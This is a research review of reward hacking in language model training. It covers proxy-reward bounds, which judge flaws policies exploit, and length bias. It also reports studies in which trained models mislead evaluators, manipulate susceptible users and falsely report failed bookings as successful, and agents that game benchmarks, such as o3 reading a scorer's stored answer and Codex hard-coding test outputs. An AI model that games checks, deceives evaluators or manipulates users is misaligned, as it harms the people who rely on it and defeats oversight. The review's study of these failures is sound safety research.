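Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect distance with the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a base policy. They measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. Any such proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. If the new policy has a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the base policy, the average error can rise by at most √χ², so

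true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound guarantees a true gain as long as the proxy has risen by more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². Karwowski and colleagues derived the same rule from the geometry of policies, with the cosine of the angle in place of the correlation.

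Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a trained policy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. They tested penalties in four simulated environments and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a gold model. An "action" penalty compares what the trained policy and the base policy do in each state, and an "occupancy" penalty compares how often they reach each combination of state and action. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

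| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action, KL | Action, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
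| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

Whether policies were compared by actions or by occupancy usually mattered more than whether the comparison used KL or chi-squared. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy when compared action by action, yet the patient's glucose eventually ends up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it has no later states to reach, but they would differ for an agent that takes many steps. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread between KL runs.

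Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) make a similar case for direct alignment in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They change one line of DPO so that it has the effect of a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty.

A small chi-squared divergence guarantees limited harm, but a large one doesn't predict harm. If a policy learns to open every answer with a polite phrase that the starting policy used once in 1,000 answers, C is 1,000 even though nothing of value has changed. Predicting harm requires knowing both the distance and which of the proxy's errors the policy is moving toward.

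### Reach: the errors a policy can find

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes produces an output that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses this fact to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. The judges in the experiment checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference solution. Some judges also accepted certain degenerate answers that contained no solution. The researchers sorted these answers into 14 patterns.

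The exposure of a pattern is the number of rewarded responses it can expect per training step:

exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of responses per step (256 here), p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

In one run, the policy produced pattern A in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The policy produced pattern B in 0.59% of responses and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy began exploiting A at step 60, whereas the judge's error rate alone would have predicted B.

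The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges in 36 main runs, 12 of which led to exploitation. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest error rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. Error rate did better at the easier task of separating patterns that a policy would exploit from those it wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

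The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers and another was 93.3% accurate, but policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted one degenerate pattern 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other. Accuracy predicted exploitation better in Wang's experiment on GSM8K, perhaps because those judges had no reference solution and made many errors on ordinary answers. If a judge is nearly perfect on ordinary answers, its remaining weaknesses may be on kinds of answers that the accuracy test doesn't include.

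Exposure matters because a pattern needs repeated rewards to spread. The first patterns to take over had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to takeover. The effect of each reward depends on the other responses to the same problem, because the training method, GRPO, samples several and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts 20% of responses, an accepted one gets an advantage of about 1.9, but if it accepts 64%, the advantage is only 0.7. All exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few honest attempts succeeded.

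The same averaging explains why a second pattern sometimes replaced the first. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can beat the average. Pattern B never beat the average in the run described above because the policy had stopped producing it. In a repeat run with a different random seed, B replaced A 20 steps after A had taken over. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw a policy exploits first, but the error rate is a better guide to where a long run may end.

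The researchers seeded these patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, in about a quarter of the examples for the main runs and 3% to 3.8% for six later ones. Without seeding, only 19 of 174,760 responses followed any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03, and at that rate a policy would need more than 8,000 steps to collect 234 rewards, whereas the runs lasted 300. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation.

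A more exploratory policy would probably change these predictions. If exploration made the policy produce A and B equally often, say in 2% of responses each, B's exposure would be 4.6 and A's 3.1, so B, which has the higher error rate, would win. Exploration would also produce patterns that no auditor had listed. More responses per step would have a similar effect, since exposure is proportional to N. A pattern that never appears in an audit of 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to 0.19 with 256 responses per step, or 19 with 25,600. A capable model that reasons about what its judge will accept might also start using a flaw that it almost never produced by chance. The experiment used one small policy and tested none of these cases.

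### Shape: errors that change the ranking

A proxy's errors matter when they change which of two responses scores higher, and they matter most when they favour a bad response that the policy can learn to produce. Other errors, such as overstating every score by the same amount, do no harm however often they occur.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where a program can compute the true score exactly. Access rules allow or block requests, each of which has ten features, such as the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all and work out which features determined the outcome. The true score rewards naming those features and penalizes naming others.

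The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against this exact verifier and against seven kinds of faulty ones. Training with exact rewards raised the policy's true score on new rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. They summarized each fault by its selection error, which is the chance that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, and by whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average.

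Faults that mostly preserved the ranking were harmless, with one exception. A verifier with one access rule missing led to true scores of 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, even though it gave explanations much lower scores than they deserved. A verifier that couldn't distinguish between related features led to 0.844 and 0.806. The run that scored 0.806 was the exception, falling short of the exact verifier by slightly more than the researchers had allowed for. A language model used as a judge had a selection error of 0.09 and led to 0.865.

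Over-generous verifiers failed differently. One checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The policy learned to name seven or eight features when three were enough. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new rules while the true score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only for missing features, and its score ended at 0.974 while the true score was 0.692.

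Random errors did about as much damage. When the verifier misread each feature with a probability of 15%, the true score fell to 0.678 and 0.648. But the verifier's own score was also low by the end, so anyone watching the run would have seen a problem. Only the over-generous verifiers produced overoptimization, in which the proxy rises while the goal falls. The fall below 0.731 is consistent with the earlier result that independent noise can't push selection below its starting point, because the error here depends on quality. Misreading lowers the score of a perfect explanation and can raise that of a bad one. Noisy training updates can also damage a policy directly. The same noise drove the true score down to 0.083 without a standard limit on the size of updates.

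A verifier that checked only the decision, not the explanation, soon gave every response full marks. The policy then had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score drifted down slightly to 0.714.

In one comparison, training against the sufficiency check did more damage when the policy was more competent. A weak model trained this way scored 0.017 lower than it did with exact rewards, a difference indistinguishable from zero. After more initial training had raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the loss was 0.087. This is one model on one task, but the result is consistent with the idea that exploiting a flaw requires some skill.

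### When updates favour wrongly accepted answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how a policy's mix of answers changes during training against a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They prove that q grows exactly when

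(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes the policy favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and is larger when wrongly accepted answers are already common.

In the simplest case, there are three answers, one of each kind, and the policy has one adjustable number for each answer. The first term is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so q grows only if it already exceeds one half. Whichever kind of accepted answer is more common earns more reward and becomes even more common. In larger models, answers share parameters, and the threshold can differ from one half.

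The share of correct answers can rise even as q grows. If the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 25% to 40%, the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 36%. It falls only when q grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. In a simulation with a fixed verifier, the starting policy determined whether more optimization did harm. Correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and declined throughout when q started at 50%.

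Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After initial training on equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted, reinforcement learning raised the acceptance rate to 99.4% and lowered correctness to 2.2%. This is a clear case of negative scaling, although the researchers had built the flaw into the verifier and had already trained the model on answers that exploited it.

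They prove that no monitor can detect such a failure from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Outside labels do help, and correctness reached 95.2% when the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates.

### Which predictions came before training

Exposure has the strongest record of advance prediction. The researchers calculated it before each run, using a formula with no fitted constants. They used the main runs to estimate when a takeover would begin, and recorded predictions for ten further runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in nine of them, and all nine takeovers began within the predicted range of steps. In the tenth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average response 26% of the time, so the pattern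 had almost no advantage. A score that subtracts the average acceptance rate from f also ranked every winner first in the main runs, but the researchers report it as a secondary analysis.

The record for ranking errors is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted before training that the sufficiency check would lead to padded explanations, but they fitted their formula for the amount of damage (selection error multiplied by the share of steps with a usable training signal) after the first set of runs. In that fit, over-generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit as overly strict ones. They then repeated the experiment with different software and models, recording their predictions in advance. The sufficiency check did some damage in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, and over-generous errors again did more damage per unit. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about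 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

Chi-squared distance is supported by proofs, but no comparable test has measured how well it predicts. Laidlaw and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true performance. A designer who can't measure the true goal would have to choose the strength in advance, though Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of strengths than the usual penalties. The growth condition from Moya and colleagues hasn't been tested as a forecast either. It describes only the next update, because the directions and q change as the policy learns.

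## Experiments on false causes and on evaluators who can be influenced

Answer length is the best-studied false cause in language model training. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by writing more, even if it adds no information. In experiments related to their scaling laws, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

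### How much of the reward was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. It used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

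The researchers then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the model before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the trained model gave few answers as short as the original ones. Tripling the KL penalty kept answers shorter and gave a share of 15%.

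The two penalties also give a rough comparison of optimization power. On WebGPT, weakening the penalty raised the total reward gain from 0.20 to 0.82, but the gain within length bins went from 0.03 to 0.02. Almost all of the extra reward therefore came from longer outputs. On RLCD, by contrast, the share of the gain within bins rose from 19% to 27%. All these figures describe the proxy, so they don't show whether true quality fell.

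In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators (language models that choose between two answers) preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length alone can't explain the annotators' preferences, though they may like long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. The training had apparently made its answers more descriptive. Miller and colleagues describe in theory how rewarding a symptom can also raise the quality behind it. On RLCD, the benefit depended on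 the KL penalty. Without it, answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped from 64% to 51%.

### Telling a causal error from an extremal one

Gao and colleagues point out that rewarding length can be an extremal or a causal error. It is extremal if longer answers are better up to some point, and causal if length never helped and only accompanied useful information. In both cases, a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually gain reward without gaining quality, so a curve of gold score against KL doesn't show which error occurred.

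To distinguish causal from extremal errors, an experimenter can lengthen answers of ordinary length without adding information, then give both versions to the reward model and to careful judges. If only the reward model prefers the longer version, the error is causal, because it appears at lengths common in the training data. If the judges also prefer longer versions at ordinary lengths and stop only at extreme lengths, the error is extremal.

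Rewriting an answer to change its length is an imperfect test because it can also change the answer's clarity or tone. A second test is to compare selection with training. Suppose an answer's length is I + P, where I is information and P is padding, and the goal is I alone. If I and P are independent and normal, with variances 4 and 1, the goal rises on average by 4/5 = 0.8 per unit of length, so a reward model that relies on length will learn to give 0.8 points per unit.

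Best-of-n sampling picks from answers that already exist, and the long ones among them contain more information. The goal therefore keeps rising by 0.8 per unit of length, as the reward model predicts. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to add padding, which raises the reward by the same 0.8 per unit but adds nothing to the goal. If the error is causal, answers found by selection should be better than equally long answers produced by training. They should be equally good if the error is purely extremal, because quality then depends on length alone.

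Real training can also add information, as it seems to have done on WebGPT, so a null result would be hard to interpret. A clear advantage for the selected answers would be good evidence of a causal error, provided the trained answers hadn't become worse in some other way.

### Reward models trained to ignore false causes

The simplest intervention is to balance the preference data by length. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation between length and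 reward from 0.67 to 0.62.

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. It works only for a false cause that the designer has already identified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to work without that knowledge by intervening on the true causes instead. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

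Their reward model is also trained on pairs of answers placed next to an unrelated question and labeled as ties. Neither answer helps with that question, so the remaining differences between them, including length, should not affect the reward. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that their reward model consistently outperformed others in best-of-n sampling as n increased. This is the most direct evidence that the benefit of causal training persists under stronger optimization, but best-of-n is a mild test because it can't train a policy to pad its answers. True quality could also decline under all the reward models even if theirs kept a steady lead.

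In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did test their method with reinforcement learning. They split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, leaving the answers and labels unchanged. The reward depends only on the first part, and training removes any information that helps predict human preferences from the second. They report that rewards became less sensitive to length and flattery, and that policies improved on mathematics and dialogue.

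It is less clear why the first part should contain only true causes. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their preferences. Training then pushes length out of the second part and favors keeping it in the first. Yang and colleagues also penalize the amount of information in the first part, but that removes length only if the content already explains the ratings so well that length adds little. The 2025 paper *Beyond Reward Hacking* instead adds a penalty meant to keep scores constant when only a false cause changes.

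Miller and colleagues' theorem suggests that knowledge of causes has to come from outside the preference data, whether from a person who suspects that length is a false cause or from a language model that lists which features should matter. Removing one false cause may leave others. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length in direct alignment, quality still declined.

### More convincing without being more correct

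Anyone can measure an answer's length. The problem is harder when the evaluator rewards answers that seem right, because the policy can then raise its score by changing what the evaluator believes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run the code.

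The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One imitated human judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitates how people usually check code. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model produced an output before or after training.

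| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, and their faulty programs were harder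 to read.

As a control, Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to make its arguments sound plausible.

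Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could fit it in context, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original result. But when they withheld the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the proxy rose. Something about the newer model or the prompts was therefore also enough to remove the decline.

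The original researchers replied that they limited information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a busy person might well skip a long passage, but it doesn't justify cutting the text given to the policy, which made honest improvement nearly impossible. The experiment is good evidence that a policy trained under those conditions can mislead people, but weak evidence about ordinary training.

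The programming result is less in doubt. The policy saw incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that policy. They also didn't repeat the human study for either task.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared human judgements only before and after training, so their human results don't show how the effect grows with optimization. *The Policy Cliff* describes the change as a leap to a persuasive style, but two measurements can't distinguish a leap from a gradual drift. The question-answering task was also poorly suited to detecting negative scaling, because the policy was right only about 52% of the time before training. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall before reaching chance.

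Wang's experiment with AI judges did follow the policies step by step. Against the 3B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell, while the judge went from accepting 57% of its answers to new problems to accepting 91%. Length doesn't seem to explain such results. In one pairing where Wang checked, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. The answers that fooled the judge were fluent solutions containing a mistake, such as a correct calculation followed by a wrong final sum.

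### Training on feedback from users

Companies can also train models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. Unlike paid annotators, users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and a policy can use this information to treat one user differently from another.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with simulated users that had received good or bad ratings. In four settings, users sought emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or political discussion. Honest or responsible answers often earned less approval. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme opinions.

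In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm with them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It would have lost the approval of the other 98% if it had encouraged harm with everyone, so it had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest reward.

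Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, and a model misbehaves with all of them and no one else, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With the same share of susceptible users, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the emotional-support setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve scores on the tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped. In the booking setting, though, the policy stopped making false claims about bookings and started steering users away from booking.

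Harmful behaviour became more extreme over the rounds of training, which is evidence that more optimization makes this failure worse. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers tuned those runs less carefully, so comparing sizes wouldn't show whether more capable models do more harm. They saw no significant increase in harm when they optimized over conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to tell whether a better method would have produced one.

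The experiment shows that training will teach a model to manipulate users even when few of them reward manipulation. It can't show how often real users reward it, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to supply the ratings. Carroll, who co-wrote both this paper and the critique of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, sees an important difference between feedback from users and feedback from annotators. The policy usually has no information about an individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

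### Whether to call this adversarial

Gao and colleagues define adversarial failure as a policy actively manipulating its proxy. The policies that misled human evaluators and simulated users could count as adversarial on this definition, since they raised their scores by influencing how they were judged. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also requires an agent with aims of its own. It is doubtful that these policies meet that requirement, because training could have produced the same behaviour by reinforcing whatever happened to win approval.

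Much of the evidence fits blind selection. Williams and colleagues used a training method that finds better-rated behaviour only through random variation in the model's answers. The model could learn to target susceptible users without a plan, because they rewarded different answers from other users and were described differently. The targeting didn't depend on the exact difference between the descriptions, and it persisted when they no longer mentioned gullibility.

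The model's written reasoning seems to suggest the opposite. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it often expressed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for the users' supposed good. The researchers are cautious about this evidence because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They had not used such reasoning in training, and they suspect that the model was justifying behaviour it had already learned.

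Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to detect deception from their programming model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on their own model. This could mean that their model had no deceptive aim, or that the detector failed to recognize a different kind of deception.

A better test would change the evaluator without further training. Suppose a policy has learned to win over evaluators who trust confident arguments, and its instructions now describe an evaluator who distrusts confidence but rarely checks sources. The policy should adapt at the first attempt if it works out how to win approval, but mostly keep its old habits if it was shaped by blind selection. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often carried over to new settings, but a habit can carry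 over without this kind of adaptation.

If a policy adapted to a new evaluator, that would show that it models whoever judges it, but it might still aim only for the approval it was trained to seek. If it repeatedly gave up approval to bring about some other outcome, and its past rewards didn't explain this, that would be evidence of a contrary aim.

Under blind selection, exploitation spreads only after it has been rewarded repeatedly, so the damage should grow with the number of samples and training steps. A policy that models its evaluator wouldn't need those rewards, so greater capability could cause a sudden failure even without more training against that evaluator.

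## Observations of released AI models and of institutions under targets

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that, among released coding agents, stronger models had a smaller gap between test scores and real performance. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone makes a policy exploit its proxy more.

### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. While working, an agent could run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test runs a query that does both. The researchers measured reward hacking by the gap, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate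 on held-out ones.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and stronger models, as ranked by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Because visible scores were close to 100%, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests a model failed. The trend is therefore mostly evidence that better models write better programs, and only weak evidence about how inclined they are to cheat. When the researchers inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked alone but broke when combined, which would also happen if an honest programmer lacked the skill for the task.

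The gap was still large for some strong models. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search procedures tested. The 90th percentile of the gap also rose with task size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained little of the variation (R² = 0.21).

In one run, the program selected for its test score failed completely at the actual goal. OpenAI's Codex, asked for a C compiler, wrote a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The same run also produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The agent caused the failure by storing answers instead of building a compiler to produce them, and the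 search procedure then kept the table over the better program because its visible score was higher.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. An appendix to the paper describes an earlier study of 43 tasks in speeding up GPU code. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the isolated speed test was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved in full training runs. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. Both results show the proxy and the goal diverging, but neither establishes negative scaling, because the gap can widen while the goal is still improving.

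### A model and its reinforcement-trained relative

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It gives agents multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or training a small model, where they can take shortcuts like copying answers from a file left beside the data or inventing the output of a step they skipped. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

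Skill probably does not explain so large a difference, since V3 completed 77.8% of tasks and R1-Zero 81.2%. But the two models share only their pretraining, so R1-Zero's high rate may come partly from lacking the training that teaches a model what users expect. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

The design also implies only about 275 scored results per model, so V3's rate rests on roughly two exploits. Thaman also breaks the rates down by type of task, with figures as low as 0.4%, which subsets of a sample this small cannot produce. That is a reason to use only the overall contrast, and with some caution. A better test would measure the exploit rate at checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run.

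DeepSeek has reported overoptimization while training a model for its own product. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking against a reward model for helpfulness, along with worse performance on complex reasoning. The gold-model experiments showed the same pattern.

Thaman's results for other companies' models are evidence against capability being the main cause of exploits. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and exploited shortcuts 11.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 completed a similar share, 88.5%, and Thaman detected no exploits on the standard tasks.

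### Why the published rates form no single curve

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, drew wide attention to the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it searched the running process for the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned that. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples under particular tasks, not as estimates of how common cheating is.

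Two evaluations from 2026 compare many models on the same tasks. In one, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking stated rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and AISI saw no clear trend with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. Sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart.

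The spread is much wider in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and wide intervals, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

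Some of the strongest models cheat least, but these rates don't show whether capability itself reduces cheating, because developers train their models differently and put different amounts of effort into suppressing it. AISI thinks that the behaviour depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on raw capability. A low rate for a strong model could mean that capability reduces cheating, or that the developer offset a tendency that capability had increased.

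The ranking also depends on the test. According to Forkast, a news site, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, but the model was unremarkable in AISI's tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites another METR result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

Comparisons of the same models in different settings show that opportunity explains part of this. METR ran o3 on general software tasks and on AI research tasks where it could read the whole scoring function. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test its "own ability", with and without defining that phrase, and counted how often Astra used a chess engine. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models security tasks with and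 without instructions not to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

| Models | Setting with less cheating | Setting with more cheating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (METR) | 0.7%, general software tasks | 30.4%, research tasks, mostly with a readable scorer |
| Astra (Hoang) | 0 of 5 games, "own ability" defined | 20 of 20 games, phrase left undefined |
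| 22 models (Kouremetis) | 8.5%, strictest instructions | 33.0%, no instruction |
| Agents in teams (Vaid) | 33%, no teammate's work to see yet | 94%, after seeing an accepted cheat |

Changing the setting can change the exploit rate as much as changing the model does. In Thaman's tests, closing off the shortcuts cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. Making the tasks harder to solve honestly while leaving the shortcuts in place raised every model's rate, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 0% to 1.8%. More tasks are easy for stronger models, so each new generation may gain less from cheating on a fixed benchmark, but developers then assign it harder work.

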